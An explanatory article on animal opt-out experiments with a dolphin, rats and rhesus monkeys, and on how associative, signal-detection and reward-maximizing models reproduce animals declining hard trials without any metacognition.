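# Associative and reinforcement-learning models that reproduce animal opt-out behavior

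## What do animals do in opt-out experiments, and what is in dispute?

In an opt-out experiment, the subject of a perception or memory test may decline a trial instead of answering it. Psychologists use the method with animals because animals cannot report doubt in words, and declining a trial is about the closest observable equivalent. Rhesus monkeys, rats and a bottlenose dolphin have mostly declined the trials they were likely to get wrong. Researchers have disagreed for decades about what this shows, because simple learning models that do not represent the animal's own mind produce much the same behavior.

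In the sparse-dense task, a standard opt-out experiment for monkeys, a monkey sees a box of scattered lit pixels on a computer screen. It has to classify the box as sparse or dense, according to whether the pixel density is below or above a cutoff set by the experimenter. A correct answer earns food. An error earns nothing and brings a timeout, during which the monkey can't work for food. A third response, the opt-out response, avoids both outcomes and starts the next trial. Monkeys classify the box when it is clearly sparse or clearly dense, but use the opt-out response much more often near the cutoff, where they can hardly tell which it is. Animal researchers also call this the escape response or the uncertainty response, though the term "uncertainty response" favors one side of the dispute.

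### A dolphin at the limit of its hearing

The method goes back to 1995, when the psychologist J. David Smith and his team tested a dolphin named Natua on the pitch of tones. In half of the trials the tone was exactly 2,100 hertz and the "high" response was correct, while in the other half it was between 1,200 and 2,099 hertz and the "low" response was correct (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019, *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*). A correct answer earned a fish, according to Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* The opt-out response earned no fish itself, but the experimenters made the next trial easy, so Natua was likely to earn one soon.

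The experimenters varied the pitch of the low tones to find Natua's threshold, the pitch at which he could no longer tell low from high. The threshold was about 2,080 hertz, and he opted out most often near 2,085 hertz. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, put the peak in opt-outs 14 hertz below the high tone, or roughly an eighth of a semitone, and they take its position as a sign that Natua was declining trials at the true limit of his hearing. Human listeners behaved in nearly the same way on this task.

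On easy trials, Natua swam toward the response paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. On some trials he slowed down, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch of the tone rated these behaviors, and from their ratings Smith's team extracted a single hesitation factor that rose and fell with pitch much as the opt-outs did. These observations come from one dolphin, however, and an animal with two almost equally strong response tendencies might waver whether or not it knows that it is unsure.

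### Rats and a smaller, certain reward

Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, tested rats at a time when the evidence for metacognition seemed to favor only people and their near relatives. The rats heard a burst of noise and judged whether it was short or long. The eight durations ran from 2 to 8 seconds in equal logarithmic steps, each about 22 percent longer than the one before (Foote, 2010, *Play It Again*). Noises of 2 to 3.62 seconds counted as short and noises of 4.42 to 8 seconds as long (Crystal, 2019, *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*). The durations nearest the boundary, 3.62 and 4.42 seconds, were the hard ones to classify.

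After the noise, the rat poked its nose into one of two openings. One led to the test, where two levers appeared, one for "short" and one for "long". A correct press earned six food pellets and a wrong press earned none. The other opening skipped the test and always delivered three pellets. On a third of the trials, called forced trials, only the test opening was available, so the rat had to answer. On the rest, called free-choice trials, it could choose either opening. Unlike the monkeys and the dolphin, the rat got food directly for declining the test, which became important to critics.

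The rats declined hard tests more often than easy ones. Their accuracy fell as the tests got harder, and it fell further when they could not decline. Foote and Crystal concluded that rats know when they do not know the answer.

That conclusion rests on three of the eight rats tested. The other five took the test about 98 percent of the time, according to a passage from the paper quoted in a LessWrong essay that is also titled *metacognition in the rat*. The experimenters attributed this to a failure to learn what the openings did, and counted those five neither for nor against metacognition. By the essay's reading of the published charts, the remaining three declined 0, 40 and 20 percent of the easiest tests and 15, 70 and 45 percent of the hardest. On the hardest noises, they were right about 75 percent of the time when they had the option to decline and just under 50 percent when they did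 not. All three changed in the predicted direction, but three animals that vary this much are weak evidence about rats in general.

### Two criteria and the birds that met one of them

In 2009, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti described in *Metacognition in animals* the two behavioral criteria that researchers were using to credit an animal with metacognition. The animal must be more likely to opt out as the task gets harder. It must also be more accurate on free-choice trials that it decides to answer than on forced trials, a difference known as the free-choice advantage.

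Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning behind the free-choice advantage. Suppose a rat hears the same difficult noise on 100 trials. On 60 of them it perceives the duration well and would be right 90 percent of the time. On the other 40 it cannot tell the duration and would be right half the time. If it must answer every trial, it gets 54 plus 20 correct, or 74 percent. If it can pick out the 40 bad trials and decline them, its accuracy on the rest is 90 percent. Declining trials at random would not improve its accuracy. So the advantage shows that something inside the animal separates its good trials from its bad ones, even when the stimulus is identical.

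Foote and Crystal had adapted this logic from a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton. Hampton's rhesus monkeys studied a picture, waited, and then either took a memory test for a peanut or declined it for a less attractive food pellet. They declined more often after long waits. One monkey was also more accurate on tests it chose than on tests it was forced to take, and this difference grew as the waits got longer.

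Jozefowiez and colleagues list rhesus monkeys, dolphins and rats among the species that researchers had judged to have metacognition. The dolphin Natua could decline any trial, so there were no forced trials against which to compare his accuracy on the trials he chose. The case for his metacognition therefore rests on where along the scale of pitches he opted out. Pigeons, by contrast, were generally no more accurate on the tests they chose than on the tests they had to take, although they declined more often as pixel densities approached the cutoff and as the delay in a memory test grew longer. An early pigeon study had suggested some signs of metacognition, but later work from the same laboratory cast doubt on that finding.

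### The terms of the argument

Both sides accept that the same stimulus can seem different to an animal from one trial to the next. A 4.42-second noise may seem to a rat to last 5 seconds on one trial and 3.8 on another, and the rat can respond only to this subjective impression, not to the actual duration. Memory tasks have a counterpart to this impression. Smith (2003), in *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology*, describes monkeys that saw four pictures in a row and then judged whether a fifth matched any of them. In his account, the likely signal was the strength of the memory trace that the fifth picture activated. The monkeys opted out most for pictures from the list positions they remembered worst.

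The value of an action is the reward that a learner expects from it in a given state. Suppose a correct press earns 6 pellets, declining earns 3, and noises that seem about 5 seconds long to the rat have been long ones 80 percent of the time. After such a noise, the "long" lever is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 pellets, the "short" lever 1.2, and declining 3. Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. A rat new to the levers will press either. If the "long" lever keeps yielding pellets after noises that seem long, the rat comes to press it after such noises, and it can learn this without being taught that the noises fall into two groups.

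Metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own perception, memory or thinking. Jozefowiez and colleagues illustrate it by asking what you were doing yesterday at about 2 p.m. and what you were doing at that hour ten years ago. Most people can tell, before trying to remember, that they can answer the first question but not the second.

Researchers disagree about what an animal needs to count as metacognitive. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review by Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), distinguishes declarative from procedural metacognition. Declarative metacognition involves metarepresentation, which is a representation of another representation or mental state. The thought "I do not remember the tone" is an example because it is about a memory, whereas "the tone was high" is a first-order thought, meaning one about the world. Procedural metacognition requires only feelings,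 such as a feeling of uncertainty, that steer behavior without any concept of knowledge or belief. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* gives the example of a rule to seek more information if something cannot be remembered easily. An animal could act on that rule without representing it.

Subias and colleagues also repeat the psychologist Josef Perner's warning to distinguish being in a state from knowing that one is in it. A rat that has trouble classifying a noise is in a state of uncertainty, but showing that this state affects the rat's behavior does not show that the rat knows it is uncertain. The distinction matters a good deal to higher-order theories of consciousness, which tie consciousness to representing one's own states.

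### Judging uncertainty or learning what pays

The two readings disagree about why a rat that has just heard a noise of middling length pokes its nose into the opening for three pellets. On the metacognitive reading, the rat declines the test because it has registered that it does not know whether the noise was short or long. On the associative reading, the rat does what has worked after noises that gave it this kind of impression. Pressing either lever has gone unrewarded about half the time, while poking its nose into the opening has always produced food. Both readings accept that the rat has this impression of the noise, but they give different accounts of how it leads to the nose poke.

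Natua's behavior can be read in the same two ways, as Smith and colleagues acknowledged in 2009, although they favored the cognitive reading. He mostly got timeouts when he responded to tones near the threshold, and opting out gave him an easy trial. He could have learned to avoid those tones as an animal avoids anything that has gone badly before. Two other features of the experiments made the associative reading easier to defend. Feedback followed every trial, so the animal could associate each outcome with the stimulus and response that had just occurred. Many laboratories also rewarded animals for declining, as with the rats' three pellets or the grape that orangutans got in one study, which could make the opt-out response attractive in its own right.

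The LessWrong essay suggests a particularly simple explanation for the rats' behavior, which is that they may have sorted the noises into short, medium and long and learned to decline after a medium one. This would explain why their accuracy was near chance on the hardest forced trials, since a rat that had classed a noise as medium would have no basis for choosing between the two levers. The explanation was proposed after the results were known and fits data from only three animals, so it is far from established, but it shows that the rats may have needed little more than three categories and a learned response to each.

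Smith and colleagues reply to this sort of account, at least for the dolphin, by arguing that there was no middle category for Natua to learn. No known auditory system, they argue, could pick out a separate class of tones so close to 2,100 hertz, with about a minute and much other noise between trials. They say that an animal at the threshold fails to tell which of two kinds of stimulus is present, rather than perceiving a third kind, like someone in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing. They add that the tendencies to respond "high" and "low" cancel out at that point, and that in many experiments opting out earns no reward that could make the animal favor it.

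The first part of this argument works well against the idea of a distinct "medium" tone, but less well against learned payoffs in general. Natua could have learned that both answers turned out badly when a tone sounded close to 2,085 hertz, without recognizing that tone as a separate pitch. The point about unrewarded opt-outs is harder to dismiss, though skipping a likely timeout still benefits an animal by giving it an earlier chance at the next fish.

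Because opt-out behavior could reflect either learned avoidance or an animal's knowledge of its own ignorance, much depended on which explanation researchers treated as the default. Comparative psychology, the study of behavior across species, has long had a rule for such cases called Morgan's canon, after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. Under this rule, researchers should prefer the explanation that relies on the lowest-level psychological process that can account for the behavior. Learned avoidance is a lower-level process than knowledge of one's own ignorance, so the burden of proof fell on those who claimed metacognition. Smith and colleagues conceded that the canon had seldom had "a fatter target".

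Crystal derives a method for designing experiments from Morgan's canon. The experimenter first assumes that an animal has working memory, associative learning and any other processes that seem reasonable, then compares it with a hypothetical animal that has the same processes plus metacognition. Only a result that the first animal could not produce is evidence of metacognition.

Not everyone accepts that lower-level explanations are better supported. Smith observes that when a person declines a hard memory test, cognitive psychologists, who mostly study people, readily assume the person felt unsure. When a monkey shows the same pattern, comparative psychologists ask for a different explanation. Marino (2004), in *Can we be too uncertain about uncertainty responses?*, summarizes the alternative proposed by Smith's group, that when humans and animals respond identically under the same conditions,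 the most parsimonious account need not be the one with the simplest cognition. One explanation for both species may be more economical than two. This is a fair objection to applying Morgan's canon automatically, but the shared explanation could also be the simpler one, since people might also skip some hard trials out of learned habit.

Researchers disagree about whether the dispute is settled. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, but this leaves open whether they have metarepresentation. In 2019 Smith and colleagues wrote that the associative debate had "largely evaporated". In the same journal issue, Crystal wrote that asserting a consensus would not resolve the controversy.

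Crystal had helped produce the rat result, so he had more reason than most to keep the metacognitive interpretation. He and Foote then tested eight more rats in a task that let them hear a noise a second time before answering. Foote concluded in her dissertation that the new data documented metacognition, but when she and Crystal later published the work, they wrote that the results were mixed and cast doubt on the earlier findings in rats. Crystal traces his change of mind to a 2008 paper from Smith's own group. It described a simulated animal that could not judge its own uncertainty but still declined the hard trials and did better on the ones it chose to answer.

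## How can fixed response strengths produce the opt-out pattern?

In 2008 Smith's group used simulations to test the evidence in its field, including the results from its own monkeys. Critics had argued that ordinary associative learning could produce the opt-out pattern if animals got food for opting out and feedback after every trial, but apparently nobody had built a working model to find out. Nobody had checked the claim in Foote and Crystal's rat paper that differences in how often particular durations earned food could not explain the free-choice advantage.

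The group's associative models use response strengths, numbers that represent how strongly each impression favors each response. The group set these strengths before the simulated animal's first trial and kept them fixed. On each trial, the animal made whichever response was strongest. To test whether fixed strengths were enough, the group first simulated an animal programmed to decline hard trials, then looked for response strengths that would reproduce its behavior.

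### A simulated rat that opts out by design

Simulation 1 imitates the rats' task. It divides noise durations from 2 to 8 seconds into 71 levels, each 2 percent longer than the one before. The boundary between short and long is level 36, which is 4 seconds. The two hardest noises in the real experiment, 3.62 and 4.42 seconds, are levels 31 and 41.

The simulated rat perceives these levels imprecisely. On each trial, the program adds a random error to the true level to produce the rat's subjective impression. The errors follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 18 levels, which is close to what Foote and Crystal observed in their rats. With errors this large, a level 31 noise, which is short, seems long on about four trials in ten.

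The simulated rat then applies two cutoffs, called criteria. It answers "short" if its impression is level 23 or below, answers "long" if it is level 49 or above, and opts out in between. On forced trials it uses a single criterion at level 36. This approach comes from signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and animals respond to noisy evidence. Smith had already used it to describe a monkey's performance in the picture-memory task. He searched 226,981 simulated animals with different criteria for the one that behaved most like the monkey.

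The group ran 10,000 free-choice trials and 10,000 forced trials at each of the 71 levels. The simulated rat opted out most often near the boundary, and it was more accurate when it chose to answer than when it was forced to. It met both usual standards for metacognition, although the group did not count this as evidence for either side. The simulation does not show where the criteria come from. An animal could set them by consciously judging its own doubt, or it could acquire them through habit.

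Simulation 2 models the monkeys' sparse-dense task in the same way. It has 41 levels of pixel density, a boundary between sparse and dense at level 21, and a perceptual error of 7 levels. The simulated monkey opts out when its impression falls between levels 16 and 26. It has no forced trials because the real monkeys could always opt out.

### Strengths that fade with distance

Simulation 3 keeps the noisy impressions but replaces the criteria with three response strengths. The "short" response is strongest for the shortest noise, at level 1, and the "long" response for the longest, at level 71. The group chose these two levels as anchors because they are the clearest examples of each category, often come first in training, and earn the most correct answers. For any impression, the strengths are:

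- "short": e^(−sens × distance from level 1)
- "long": e^(−sens × distance from level 71)
- opting out: the same number at every level

The parameter "sens" sets how steeply a response weakens as the impression moves away from its anchor. This weakening is a case of generalization, in which a response learned for one stimulus carries over to similar ones. Its exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that confusions between stimuli fall off exponentially with psychological distance. Opting out has a constant strength because it always brings the same food, whatever noise came before. On forced trials, the simulated rat makes the stronger of the two remaining responses, which is the one with the nearer anchor.

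The group found that a steepness of 0.098 and an opt-out strength of 0.110 best matched Simulation 1. With these values, the model's rates of opting out, of correct answers on chosen tests and of correct answers on forced tests differed from the target by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. A second run of Simulation 1 differed from the first by 0.5 points, so the associative model matched the target about as closely as could be expected.

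A short calculation shows why the match is so close. The "short" response loses to opting out where its strength has dropped to 0.110:

e^(−0.098 × d) = 0.110, so d = ln(1/0.110) / 0.098 ≈ 22.5 levels

Going 22.5 levels up from level 1 gives 23.5, and going the same distance down from level 71 gives 48.5. The simulated rat therefore opts out when its impression falls between about levels 23.5 and 48.5, that is, when the noise seems to last between 3.1 and 5.1 seconds. The two sloping curves and the flat line divide the scale in almost the same places as the target rat's criteria, which were at 23 and 49.

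The animal's responses depend only on these crossing points, so many other values would have worked equally well. For example, a steepness of 0.05 and an opt-out strength of 0.324 give the same crossings and the same response on every trial. The curves also don't have to be exponential, since any curve that falls steadily from the anchors could cross a flat line at those points. The fit shows that response strengths are sufficient to produce the pattern, but it isn't evidence for these particular strengths. The two models are also almost the same formally.

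This also explains why the model still fit so well when the group varied the target. It generated 49 versions of Simulation 1, with perceptual errors from 9 to 27 levels and opt-out regions from 8 to 44 levels wide. The average deviation across all 49 was 0.9 percentage points.

The target was a simulated rat, however, and the real rats behaved somewhat differently. With the best-fitting strengths and a perceptual error of 18 levels, the model opts out on about 10 percent of the easiest trials and 50 percent of the hardest ones that the rats faced, which is within the range of the three rats. But on the hardest trials, its accuracy is about 67 percent when it chooses to answer and 61 percent when it has to. This 6-point advantage is much smaller than the rats' advantage of about 25 points. The rats' figure is imprecise because there were only three of them, but the model matches the direction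 of their advantage much better than its size.

Some evidence from live animals also suggests that the food mattered. In unpublished work by Smith and a colleague, rats that earned nothing for opting out did not learn to decline the trials near their threshold, whereas Foote and Crystal's rats, which got three pellets for declining, did. This difference would be expected if the pellets gave the opt-out response its strength, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways too.

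### Strengths based on past errors

Experimenters can solve the problem of food for opting out by withholding the food, as Smith's group had already done in the sparse-dense task. Simulation 4 shows that this precaution is not enough when the animal gets feedback after every answer.

The group first gave a simulated monkey 10,000 forced trials at each density level except the boundary. For each impression, the program recorded how often the monkey answered wrongly. Errors were rare when a box seemed very sparse or very dense, and the error rate approached one half when it seemed close to the boundary. In the main simulation, the strength of the better answer was e^(−sens × error rate), using the error rate recorded for that impression. Opting out again had a small constant strength, this time because it always had the same neutral result.

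The best fit used a steepness of 0.104 and an opt-out strength of 0.095, and its response rates differed from those of Simulation 2 by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The crossing point, calculated as before but now as an error rate in percent, is ln(1/0.095) / 0.104, or about 22.6. The simulated monkey opts out when impressions like the current one have led to mistakes more than about 23 percent of the time. For a perceptual error of 7 levels, that happens between about levels 16 and 26, where the target monkey had its criteria.

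In this avoidance model, the simulated monkey stays away from answers that have often led to timeouts, which leaves opting out as the only other response. Its behavior depends on a record of outcomes, with no estimate of how sure it is on the current trial. The model has no variable for difficulty apart from the history of errors, though a human observer might describe such an animal as cautious about difficult boxes.

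The result depends heavily on two assumptions. First, the record of errors is complete before the test starts. A real monkey would have to build that record from experience, and once it began to opt out, it would get less and less experience of answering near the boundary. Second, the group set the strength of the opt-out response to whatever value fitted best, and nothing in the simulation explains why skipping a trial should be worth that much to an animal.

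### Why chosen answers are more accurate

The free-choice advantage appeared in Simulation 3, although many researchers had thought it ruled out explanations like these. Smith's group used a small example to show where the advantage came from.

Suppose a simulated rat hears 500 noises at each of four levels: 20 and 30, which are short, and 42 and 52, which are long. The boundary is at level 36 as before. This time, every noise seems either 10 levels lower or 10 levels higher than it is, with equal probability. On free-choice trials, the rat answers "short" if the noise seems to be at level 31 or below, answers "long" if it seems to be at level 41 or above, and opts out in between.

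| True level | Impression | Trials | Forced to answer | Free to opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (short) | 10 | 250 | Correct | Correct |
| 20 (short) | 30 | 250 | Correct | Correct |
| 30 (short) | 20 | 250 | Correct | Correct |
| 30 (short) | 40 | 250 | Wrong | Opts out |
| 42 (long) | 32 | 250 | Wrong | Opts out |
| 42 (long) | 52 | 250 | Correct | Correct |
| 52 (long) | 42 | 250 | Correct | Correct |
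| 52 (long) | 62 | 250 | Correct | Correct |

The rat gets 1,500 of 2,000 trials right, or 75 percent, when it has to answer every one. When it can opt out, it declines the 500 trials it would have got wrong and gets all the others right. For the level 30 noise alone, its accuracy rises from 50 to 100 percent, even though the noise is identical every time.

The rat cannot tell whether it has overestimated or underestimated a noise, but it doesn't need to. If a level 30 noise seems like level 20, it seems clearly short, and "short" is the right answer. If it seems like level 40, it seems close to the boundary, and the rat opts out. Because harmless errors push impressions toward the ends of the scale and harmful ones leave them near the middle, the impression is a good guide to whether an answer will be correct, without any separate judgment of confidence.

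So the animal's first-order impression of the noise can separate its good trials from its bad ones. The score in the example is perfect because the errors are unusually tidy. With bell-shaped errors, some accepted trials still go wrong, so the advantage in Simulation 3 is smaller, but it arises in the same way.

The group's explanation does not show that rats or monkeys lack metacognition, because an animal that judged its own confidence would also be more accurate on the trials it chose to take. But it does show that this accuracy advantage cannot distinguish animals that judge their confidence from animals that don't. This removed the main argument for preferring the metacognitive interpretation of several experiments.

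### Extending the scheme to the dolphin

The same scheme ought to apply to Natua's task, a pitch discrimination with an opt-out, but Simulation 3 does not transfer directly. If the anchors were the two ends of the pitch range, 1,200 and 2,100 hertz, and both responses weakened at the same rate, the curves would cross halfway, at 1,650 hertz, whereas Natua opted out most near 2,085. Giving the "high" response a much steeper curve could move the crossing, but this would need an extra parameter and a reason for choosing it.

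The error-based strengths of Simulation 4 are a better match. A tone of 1,300 hertz hardly ever sounds like 2,100, so the "low" response to it almost always succeeds and stays strong. Errors accumulate just below 2,100 hertz, where Natua's hearing could no longer separate the two kinds of tone, so both answers would be weak there. Opting out would have a modest strength at every frequency, because it always led to an easy trial and a likely fish, and it would be the strongest response only in that narrow region.

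The 2019 article by Smith and colleagues describes this account in words when explaining how later associative models work. It describes a row of internal registers, ordered from low tones to high, each holding response strengths that change with the outcomes of trials. Nobody seems to have published a fit of such strengths to data from the dolphin Natua, though it is reasonable to expect that one would succeed, given how easily the model fits other tasks.

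The 2019 article extends the argument that Natua had no middle category to learn, and predicts that nobody will ever condition a reflex such as salivation or blinking to a feeling of uncertainty. Failure to condition such a reflex would not count against the 2008 models, because their opt-out response has the same strength for every tone. It wins near the threshold only because the other responses are weak there.

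The group's other point, about unrewarded opt-outs, has more force here. If opting out earns nothing, why should it have any strength at all?

### How far does the flat line reach?

Crystal and Foote (2009) tried to answer this in an article also titled *Metacognition in animals*. They accepted that the 2008 model explained their own rat data, then asked how much of the remaining evidence it could explain. Their argument depends on the opt-out response having the same strength for every stimulus. Earlier critics had mostly supposed that animals learn to opt out when particular stimuli are present, and researchers had designed experiments to rule this out. Those experiments do not rule out an opt-out response of constant strength, because it does not depend on particular stimuli.

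Crystal and Foote first apply their account to Hampton's monkeys, which declined memory tests more often after long waits. They replace the scale of durations with the fading of a memory trace. Just after the monkey has studied a picture, the trace is strong, and so is the tendency to choose the matching picture. This tendency weakens as the trace fades, and after a long enough wait it drops below the constant strength of opting out. Hampton's monkeys also tended to decline the test on trials with no picture to study. On the associative account, the most recent trace on those trials came from the previous trial and had faded even further, so the tendency to choose a picture would again be weaker than the tendency to opt out.

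Smith and colleagues object that this stretches the idea of a stimulus too far. Every picture in these memory tasks served equally often as a right and a wrong answer, so no picture could signal that the monkey should opt out. The monkeys had to rely on the state of their memory, which the group considers very different from reacting to something unpleasant in front of them. Crystal and Foote reply that all representations are internal, and that a monkey picking out the matching picture also relies on its memory trace, which nobody calls metacognition. Their reply seems logically right, since a weak memory can change behavior without the animal representing it as weak, but it does not establish that Hampton's monkeys had no such representation.

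Crystal and Foote examined unrewarded opt-outs in an experiment where two rhesus monkeys used a joystick to judge whether a screen showed more or fewer dots than a central number. Moving the joystick down to a question mark ended the trial without food or a timeout. The experimenters had tried to make this the purest opt-out response possible, but Crystal and Foote point to two remaining sources of reward. The monkeys had earned food for moving the joystick down in earlier experiments, and opting out of a hard trial saved them from a likely 20-second timeout.

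To test the second idea, Crystal and Foote simulated the task with opt-out strengths from 0 to 1 and measured the food earned per minute, which peaked at one particular strength. A correct answer earned one pellet, and each trial took about three seconds, plus the timeout after an error. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit of opting out, assuming the central number is 5 and the other numbers from 1 to 9 are equally common. A monkey that never opts out would earn about 11 pellets a minute, and one that opts out whenever the number seems to be within one of the center would earn about 13. A monkey that always opts out would earn nothing.

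Smith and colleagues think this argument assumes what it should explain. They say that opting out brings food sooner only if the animal does it on hard trials, so the animal must already have some way to monitor difficulty. But the simulated animal becomes selective without monitoring anything, because its answer strengths are low near the central number and the constant opt-out strength exceeds them there. The simulation shows that a best opt-out strength exists, but it doesn't explain how a monkey would find it.

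Crystal and Foote also consider transfer tests, in which an animal that has learned to opt out in one task meets new stimuli. Such tests are commonly used to show that a response does not depend on particular stimuli. If the animal already knows the new discrimination but has never had the chance to opt out of it, earlier training will have left its answers weak near the boundary. A flat opt-out strength carried over from the other task would therefore exceed the strength of those answers immediately, and the animal would opt out on the hard trials. If the new task is completely unfamiliar, all the answers are weak, so the animal should opt out by default.

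That last prediction bears on a result that Smith's group had cited as evidence against associative accounts. Rhesus monkeys faced a series of new problems, each with two unfamiliar shapes and six trials, and could opt out to get a hint. They opted out more on the first trial of a problem, when they could not know the answer, than on the other five. By Crystal and Foote's reasoning, the monkeys may have done this because neither shape had any strength yet. Crystal and Foote admit that this kind of transfer is the hardest to model, because it requires assumptions about responses the animal has never learned.

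Apart from the calculation of food per minute, these extensions are diagrams and verbal arguments, with no fits to the monkeys' data. Crystal and Foote also apply the model to a monkey that received feedback only at the end of each block of trials, but they need an additional bias to place its opt-outs correctly. The flat line is also very easy to defend, because almost any trained animal has earned food for some similar movement, and Crystal and Foote themselves doubt that an animal would use an opt-out response that had never brought any reward. Experimenters may therefore never succeed in eliminating the flat line by removing rewards. Looking for behavior that the flat line cannot produce is more promising.

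Crystal and Foote would accept that animals have metacognition if a new experiment produced results that metacognition could explain and the simpler models could not. They would then be willing to reinterpret the older results as metacognitive too.

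## Why would a reward maximizer ever decline a test?

The fixed-strength models assign the opt-out response whatever strength fits best, but they don't explain why an animal should value it that much. Jozefowiez and colleagues tried to derive the response's value from the food on offer. Their behavioral economic model (BEM) assumes that an animal always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. They first built it to explain how food affects the way animals time intervals, and it contains nothing designed for opt-out experiments. In its simplest form, though, it predicts that an animal will never decline a test in the rats' task.

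### From impressions to payoffs

The model assumes that perception is noisy and works on a logarithmic scale, as in the Weber-Fechner law. A stimulus of intensity I produces a subjective impression x, drawn from a bell curve with mean ln I and a fixed standard deviation σ. Equal ratios are equal distances on this scale, so errors grow in proportion to the stimulus. With σ at 0.38, a 2-second noise seems to last between about 1.4 and 2.9 seconds on two trials in three, and an 8-second noise between about 5.5 and 11.7. Jozefowiez and colleagues say that other kinds of perceptual noise would lead to the same general predictions.

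The animal then chooses by expected payoff. If a response earns an amount A of food when stimulus S is present and nothing otherwise, its payoff after impression x is:

Q(x) = P(S | x) × A

P(S | x) is the probability that S was present, given the impression. Bayes' theorem supplies it:

P(S | x) = P(S) × P(x | S) / P(x)

P(S) is how often the experimenter presents S, P(x | S) is how often S produces the impression x, and P(x) is how often x occurs overall.

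In the rats' task, S stands for all the long noises together. If the eight durations are equally common and σ is 0.38, a noise that seems to last 6 seconds is long about 84 percent of the time. The "long" lever is then worth 0.84 × 6, or about 5 pellets, and the "short" lever is worth about 1. For a noise that seems to last 4.5 seconds, the probability is only 61 percent, so the levers are worth 3.7 and 2.3 pellets.

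The formula gives the average payoff from pressing a lever many times after similar impressions. The model assumes that the rat has already learned these averages, so the rat doesn't have to use the formula. It then always chooses the response with the highest average payoff. Jozefowiez and colleagues say that this rule leaves no room for uncertainty in the model.

### Three certain pellets or a gamble for six

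A rat that hears the 4.5-second noise can also poke its nose into the other opening for three pellets. That is less than the 3.7 it can expect from the test, so it should take the test. The same holds for every other impression. With two levers, the better one is correct at least half the time, which makes it worth at least 0.5 × 6 = 3 pellets. Declining at best equals a pure guess, so a rat that maximizes its average number of pellets has no reason to decline.

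This result depends on the numbers in the experiment. With four levers, a pure guess would be worth 1.5 pellets, so the same rat would decline the test and take three. With two levers, and half the reward of a correct answer for declining, the model needs another assumption to explain why the rat declines.

Jozefowiez and colleagues add risk aversion, a preference for a fixed amount over a variable amount with the same average. A risk-averse animal would rather get two pellets every time than have an even chance of one or three. The usual explanation is that each additional pellet is worth less to the animal than the one before. In the model, the subjective value of an amount A is A^c. The animal is risk-neutral when c is 1, risk-averse when c is lower, and risk-prone when c is higher.

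The rat now declines when

p × 6^c < 3^c, or p < 0.5^c

where p is the probability that the better lever is correct. The exponent that best fits the rats' choices is 0.46, and 0.5^0.46 is about 0.73. Half the food is worth 73 percent as much to this rat as all of it, so it declines whenever its chance of being correct is below 73 percent. It takes the test after the noise that seems to last 6 seconds and declines after the one that seems to last 4.5.

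This much risk aversion may be realistic, since some independent evidence suggests that rats dislike gambles. In *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions*, 19 of 22 rats were risk averse when choosing between a lottery and a sure reward. Constantinople and colleagues, in *An analysis of decision under risk in rats*, also found that the value of a reward to rats was not proportional to its size. A reinforcement-learning model that learned from these subjective values reproduced the rats' choices, including changes from trial to trial.

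But other animals have preferred the gamble. *Sex Differences in Risk Preference and c-Fos Expression in Paraventricular Thalamic Nucleus* cites many experiments in which monkeys and rats sought risk, and its own rats also chose the risky option more often. The two monkeys in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* sought risk when the amounts of juice were small and avoided it when they were larger. No single exponent can describe those monkeys, because A^c with c below 1 implies risk aversion at every amount. So risk aversion is a plausible assumption for Foote and Crystal's rats but not a certain one, especially as Jozefowiez and colleagues estimated c from the same choices it was supposed to explain.

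The assumption suggests another reason why five of the eight rats almost never declined. These rats may have learned what the openings did but been close to neutral about risk, whereas the experimenters thought they had failed to learn it. A simple test would be to offer each rat a choice between three certain pellets and an even chance of six, with no noise to classify.

### How well does the model fit the rats?

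To fit the model, Jozefowiez and colleagues first chose σ to match the rats' accuracy on forced trials, where risk aversion makes no difference, and then chose c to match how often the rats declined. They did not use the rats' accuracy on chosen tests to fit either parameter, so the model's accuracy on those tests is a prediction.

The table shows what the fitted values imply, assuming again that the eight durations are equally common.

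| Noise (seconds) | Tests declined | Correct when forced | Correct when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.62 or 4.42 | 47% | 60% | 66% |
| 2.97 or 5.38 | 37% | 78% | 88% |
| 2.44 or 6.56 | 23% | 90% | 97% |
| 2 or 8 | 11% | 97% | 99% |

The simulated rat meets both criteria for metacognition. It declines the test when a noise seems to last between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds, almost exactly the range in which the 2008 model's fixed response strengths also led to opting out. But here the food and the rat's attitude to risk determine where that range lies.

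The model matches the real rats less well in two respects. It declines 11 percent of the easiest tests, whereas the three rats declined about 20 percent on average. It also predicts a free-choice advantage at every duration, whereas the rats had one only on the hardest noises. On those noises, the model's advantage is much smaller than theirs, as it was in the 2008 simulation. Some other settings of the model produced a more limited advantage, but the settings that fitted the rats best did not.

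Jozefowiez and colleagues call these misses irrelevant to their main point, that a model without metacognition can pass both tests. That is fair when judging whether the model meets the criteria, but the model is less convincing as an explanation of what these three rats were doing, because its one real prediction has the wrong size and the wrong pattern across durations.

### When declining earns nothing

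In many of the monkey experiments, opting out earns nothing, but it can still be worthwhile because an error brings a timeout. The same reasoning gives a rule for these cases.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an error costs k, and declining is worth 0. An animal with probability p of being correct can expect p − k(1 − p) from answering. This is negative when

p < k / (1 + k)

so an animal that maximizes its payoff declines below that probability, which is its opt-out threshold. If an error costs three times what a correct answer earns, k is 3 and the threshold is 0.75:

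- At p = 0.95, answering is worth 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80.
- At p = 0.80, it is worth 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.20.
- At p = 0.60, it is worth 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.60.

The animal answers in the first two cases and declines in the last. Declining requires a penalty for errors but not risk aversion. With two possible answers, p never falls below 0.5, so an unrewarded opt-out is worth using only if k is greater than 1.

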